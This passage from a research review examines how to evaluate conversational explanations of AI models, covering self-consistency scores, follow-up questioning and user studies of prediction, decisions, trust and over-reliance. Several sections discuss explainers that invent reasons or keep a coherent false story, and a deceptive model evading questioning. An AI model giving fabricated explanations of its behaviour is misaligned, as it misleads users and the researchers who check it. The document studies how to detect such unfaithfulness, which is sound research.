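End-task results are the most practical measure. A chess player's rating may rise after lessons from a model, or a developer may fix a faulty model faster. Such results are good reasons to use an explainer, but weak evidence that it is faithful. The refused applicant could raise her income, apply again and get the loan, so the conversation would count as a success even though the rule was false. The false rule would cause trouble only when her brother relied on it. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues also recognize that a test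 of whether conversations help people improve a model may measure only the improvement, which other methods could achieve without explaining anything.

### Agreement between turns

An evaluator can also check whether a system contradicts itself. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, defined a score for this in order to improve simulated users, who may, for example, start as school students and suddenly reason like postgraduates. A language model compares each statement with every earlier one:

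line-to-line consistency = average over turns 2 to T of [1 if the statement contradicts no earlier statement, otherwise 0]

Here T is the number of statements. Training with scores like this as rewards reduced the simulated users' inconsistency by more than 55%. The same formula would work for an explainer's replies, but it would compare them only with one another, not with the explained model.

Suppose an explainer falsely tells the refused applicant that her debt counted against her, then gives the right answer in its next four replies. The score is 0 because those four replies contradict the first, even though they are true. An explainer that repeats the falsehood in all five replies scores 1.

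Comparing statements in pairs also misses some contradictions. "Every applicant with a high income gets a loan", "your brother has a high income" and "the model refuses your brother" cannot all be true, but any two of them can. A judge that reads the whole conversation at once could catch this if it connects the three statements. The original loan conversation contains no contradiction to catch, because its statements are all true.

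*Self-CTRL* (2026) tests behavioural faithfulness using a stricter idea of consistency for language models that explain themselves. An explanation counts as consistent only if it predicts what the model does elsewhere, so a model cannot pass by repeating itself. For example, if a model says that it declines requests involving cultural discrimination, the evaluator sends it such requests separately and checks whether it declines them.

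### What follow-up questions can expose

Despite these difficulties, a conversation lets users test what they have concluded from an explanation, which a fixed explanation does not. The refused applicant can discover her mistake with one more question. If she describes her brother and asks whether he would get the loan, the system can run the model and report a refusal. If she had instead received a letter that named her income as the reason, she could have drawn the same false conclusion with no way to test it.

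Follow-up questions can also expose an explainer that invents its reasons. Suppose each question has a 20% chance of exposing an invented reason, independently of the others. Five questions would then have a 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67% chance of exposing it. The chance would be much lower for an explainer that keeps to one coherent false story, because questions the story can answer would expose nothing.

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues expect long questioning to be hard even for a deceptive model, because it must avoid contradicting itself. They also imagine researchers talking to a model while switching off or strengthening parts of its internal computation, much as surgeons talk to patients during awake brain surgery. The researchers could then compare what the model says about each change with what they actually did. This is only a proposal, and they still consider direct inspection of the model's internals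 better suited to high-stakes cases in which a model may be deceptive.

All of this depends on users asking the right questions. In Huang's data, only 20.5% of the real users who replied pushed back after the assistant clearly challenged them, and 8.2% did so after it endorsed their view. An applicant who asks whether a high income would have got her the loan, and is told that it would, has little reason to ask about flagged postcodes.

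## What studies with people measure

To find out whether people learn more when they can ask questions, researchers give some of them an interactive explanation and others a fixed one. Their experiments report four outcomes, which are easy to confuse:

- prediction: whether people can tell what the explained model will do in a new case;
- decisions: whether people do better at the task the model is supposed to help with;
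- felt understanding: whether people say they understand;
- trust: whether people say they trust the system, or follow its advice.

A loan officer might correctly predict every refusal by the invented lender's model and still make bad loans, if a missed payment and a low income are poor predictors of repayment. Another officer might misunderstand the model's rule, feel sure they understand it, and follow the model's advice every time.

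### Predicting the model

The best evidence that interactive explanations help people understand a model comes from Mindlin and colleagues. They recruited 200 people online to learn how a model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. One group picked questions from a list, such as which attributes mattered most or what would happen if one of them changed, and read the answers in a chat window. The other group got all the answers in a single report. Before and after reading the explanations, everyone predicted the model's output for the same set of cases, without any explanations in view. The groups did about equally well at first, but afterwards the interactive group did significantly better (p = 0.004). It did not report significantly more understanding or confidence.

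The analysis covers only 107 of the 200 people. Mindlin and colleagues excluded, among others, anyone who justified a final prediction by "Work Life Balance", a random attribute they had added that had no effect on the model. They meant this to check attention, but it also removes people who paid attention and misunderstood the model. The remaining groups were nearly equal in size (53 and 54), which makes a large bias less likely. The cases people explored were altered versions of the test cases, so the result may not extend to very different cases.

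Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, found no such advantage. Their 42 participants studied a model that predicts hourly bicycle rentals. One group could question an assistant built on a language model, while the other could read answers to common questions. Both groups then answered multiple-choice questions about the model without this help. The conversational group got 50% right and the other group 47%, where guessing would give 20%. On questions about where the model was unreliable, the conversational group got 34% right and the other group 31%, where guessing would give 17%.

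Kruschel and colleagues do not expect a much larger sample to change this result. But with about 21 people in each group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is very large, around 0.9 standard deviations, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

Some tests look similar but take their correct answers from the explanation instead of the model. Nguyen and colleagues had 30 people answer questions about a diabetes model using TalkToModel, both in its original form and with SimXAI as its conversational layer. Accuracy rose from 59.0% to 92.1% with SimXAI, although the explanation tools stayed the same. People could use the system during the test and answer the questions from its output, so someone who correctly read a false output would have scored a point.

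*Explanation Navigator* describes a stricter test, with 316 participants. They first studied explanations of a credit model's scores for two applicants, then answered questions about two new applicants without a chatbot. Some questions could not be answered from the explanation, and the correct response was to say so. For example, one cannot tell from a list of importance numbers whether raising a feature would raise the score. People who had seen only such lists recognized 28.7% of these questions as unanswerable, compared with 65.7% for people who had used a chatbot that pointed out such limits and supplied a more suitable explanation.

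This is a useful skill, but it is a skill at reading explanations, and people can read a false explanation perfectly.

### Making better decisions

Zhang, Yang and Li (2023), in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, asked 120 people to pick the most accurate of three image classifiers. All three gave the same answers on the images shown, so participants had only the heat maps to go on. After a first attempt, half of them chatted with what they believed was an AI system, though a human expert was writing the replies. The others spent 15 minutes reading the explanations on their own. Everyone then tried again. The table gives the results before and after, with ratings on a scale from 1 to 7:

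| Heat maps | Activity | Correct choices | Felt understanding | Trust in the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | conversation | 38% → 53% | 4.0 → 5.3 | 4.2 → 4.9 |
| LIME | reading | 37% → 40% | 4.6 → 4.6 | 4.4 → 4.4 |
| Grad-CAM | conversation | 82% → 92% | 4.2 → 5.4 | 4.4 → 5.2 |
| Grad-CAM | reading | 81% → 79% | 4.1 → 4.4 | 4.2 → 4.4 |

Conversation clearly helped people use the heat maps. Many of their questions were about basic ideas in machine learning or how the explanation methods worked, and a good teacher can answer such questions even if the maps are poor.

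Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose images for which the more accurate classifiers had more sensible maps, so a participant could succeed by picking the most plausible map. This strategy would fail if an accurate classifier relied on something strange. The results are therefore not evidence that the maps were faithful, and the much higher scores with Grad-CAM do not show that it is the more faithful method.

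In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues, 2024), interaction made almost no difference to how accurately people judged a classifier's answers. Eighteen people, most of them graduate students in machine learning, made 1,400 decisions about whether a bird classifier had named the right species. The classifier compares patches of a photograph with patches of labelled examples. In some sessions people saw only this comparison, and in others they could also choose which patches the classifier should use and see whether its answer changed. They judged the original answer correctly 73.6% of the time with this control and 72.7% without it.

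When the classifier was wrong and kept its answer after the user's changes, users judged it correctly only 52.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% when the changes led it to the right answer. The reruns gave users true information about how the classifier behaved, but many users apparently assumed that a stable answer was correct.

People can also make good decisions without understanding the model. In the bicycle experiment, participants' predictions were off by 99 rentals on average, compared with 121 for the model. Kruschel and colleagues had trained the model on too little data, and it made implausible predictions, such as higher demand in strong wind. Anyone who knows that strong wind discourages cycling could correct that prediction without looking at an explanation.

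### Feeling that one understands

In the heat-map experiment, people's felt understanding and performance both rose after a conversation, but the two do not always rise together. Mindlin and colleagues compared the 15 interactive users who improved most with the 15 who improved least. Those who improved most asked more often what would happen if a single attribute changed, yet both groups rated this kind of answer the least useful. In *Explanation Navigator*, a restricted chatbot that only pointed out an explanation's limits made people better at interpreting importance numbers, but these people rated the explanation as less detailed than people without a chatbot did.

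An evaluation that relies on ratings would miss such cases. *Tell me more* (Wijekoon, Corsar and colleagues, 2024) compared two loan chatbots, only one of which allowed follow-ups to an explanation. Satisfaction ratings from the 54 participants were mostly higher with follow-ups. The study did not test whether participants had learned anything true about the model.

### Trust and over-reliance

Trust is desirable only when the system deserves it. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, studied over-reliance, which means following an AI system's advice when it is wrong. Their 306 participants judged ten loan applications each, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group got only the advice. The others could also consult explanations through a dashboard or one of three conversational systems:

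| Explanations | Final decisions that agreed with the AI | Correct first answers kept when the AI was wrong | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 86% | 29% | 65% |
| Conversation with set options | 89% | 23% | 67% |
| The same, steered towards the user's own reasons | 85% | 26% | 64% |
| Conversation with a language model | 89% | 11% | 63% |

When people were right and the AI was wrong, those without explanations kept their answer more than half the time, compared with about one time in nine for those with the language model. People with explanations also switched more often to the AI's answer when it was right, which made up for most of the lost accuracy. The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, so a study that reported only accuracy would have missed the over-reliance.

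The dashboard had much of the same effect, so conversation was not the only cause. But the language model led to significantly more over-reliance. He et al. suspect that fluent replies give people an illusion of understanding.

The paper's abstract reports that conversation also improved understanding, but the tests showed no significant improvement over the dashboard, and the language-model group did worse on the one objective measure. That measure compared the three features people said mattered most to their own decisions with the features SHAP ranked highest. It is a weak test of understanding because someone with good reasons to disagree with the model would score low.

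### Why a user's success is not a faithfulness score

Of the four outcomes, only prediction gives direct evidence about faithfulness, and only about faithfulness to the model's behaviour. Better decisions are at most indirect evidence, and people's trust and their feeling of understanding are no evidence that an explanation is true.

Even users' accuracy at predicting a model doesn't measure how faithful its explanations are. In Mindlin and colleagues' experiment, SimXAI raised that accuracy by 33 points without changing the tools that produced TalkToModel's explanations. Both groups had access to the same explanations, so any score for the explanations themselves would have been the same for both. The difference in accuracy came from how people worked through them.

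Faithful explanations can also score low in studies with people. The bicycle model computes its predictions from the same feature curves that participants saw, so the curves were faithful almost by construction, yet participants got about half the questions about the model wrong. In a scenario from Mathur and Desai, a health app accurately tells a 72-year-old woman which of her readings caused a warning, but in such technical language that she never mentions it to her doctor. This true explanation would score low on a test of her understanding.

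False explanations may reduce people's trust in a system only slightly. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed ages with help from a model, and some of them saw misleading or random heat maps. Their guesses were not significantly further from the model's predictions than the guesses of people who saw no heat map. Participants rated the random maps 4.71 out of 7 for how reasonable they seemed, compared with 5.37 for the good ones. However, the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a sizable loss of trust.

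### Corrupted explanations as a control

Researchers could separate the effect of an explanation's accuracy from these other influences by giving some people the same interface with deliberately false explanations. In a conversation, the false answers have to be consistent with each other, or users will notice the contradictions. One way to keep them consistent is to connect the interface to a different model.

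For the invented lender, whose model refuses applicants with a missed payment and an income below $30,000, the false version could explain a model that refuses those who have missed a payment and have been in their job for less than a year. Both models refuse the applicant who earns $25,000 and started her job three months ago, and both rules sound sensible. The researchers then ask people to predict the real model's decisions on cases where the two rules disagree and that nobody asked about in the conversation:

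| Test applicant, with a missed payment | Real model | Prediction from the false explanation |
|---|---|---|
| $45,000, three months in the job | approve | refuse |
| $25,000, ten years in the job | refuse | approve |

The false version must also cover the answers to "what if" questions. If those answers came from the real model, a persistent user could work out the real rule despite the false explanations. That setup would be worth testing with an extra group, to see whether conversation helps people catch a bad explanation.

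Suppose researchers assign people at random to a fixed report or a conversation, with true or false explanations, and get these results on the full set of test cases:

| Format | False explanations | True explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed report | 62% | 70% |
| Conversation | 74% | 85% |

Conversation raises scores by 15 points when the explanations are true (from 70 to 85) and by 12 points when they are false (from 62 to 74). The gain with false explanations may come from people spending longer on the task or thinking harder about the cases. Only 3 of the 15 points therefore depend on the explanations being true. An ordinary comparison of the two formats would have measured the full 15 points, because it doesn't include false explanations.

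Two more groups of participants would make these numbers easier to interpret. One would see the model's decisions without explanations, which would help show whether a gap between true and false explanations arises because the true ones help or because the false ones mislead. This group would also show how well people do with prior knowledge alone. The other would read transcripts of other people's conversations, which would separate the benefit of choosing the questions from the benefit of the answers.

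None of the experiments above used this design, but several tested parts of it with fixed explanations. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) describes an experiment that varies both whether an explanation is faithful and whether it fits what people already believe, which keeps plausibility separate from faithfulness. But the experiment measures trust, by asking people whether they would recommend the model.

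*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) reports a placebo test of written explanations in which people judged how large a model's error was. The real explanations were written for the case being judged, and the placebos were written for a different case. Accuracy was 47.9% with real explanations, 45.8% with placebos and 45.0% with no text, and the differences were not significant. Confidence was significantly higher with real explanations than with no text, but did not differ significantly between real explanations and placebos. All three conditions also included SHAP values, so the texts may have had little to add.

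*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people predict a classifier's answers better when its explanations are more correct. The researchers invented a classifier for graphs of measurements over time, so they knew exactly which stretch of each graph determined its class. The task was artificial, so participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Each explanation was a highlighted stretch of the graph that overlapped the true one by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the participant's group. The 200 participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted the classifier's answers for another 20 without feedback.

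People predicted less accurately with 70% overlap than with 100%, but 55% was no worse than 70%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. A modest improvement in a faithfulness score may therefore make no noticeable difference to users. Even with perfect highlighting, only some participants did well. Some predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the classifier used. People's ratings of their own understanding matched their accuracy only when the highlighting was fully correct, so these ratings are least informative when an explanation is faulty.

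An interactive version would also need a model with a known rule. Otherwise, if the supposedly true explanations did no better than the false ones, researchers could not tell whether people had ignored the explanations or the supposedly true ones were wrong too. It would need many participants, because showing that accuracy matters more in a conversation than in a report means comparing two differences, which takes about four times as many people as detecting a single difference of the same size.
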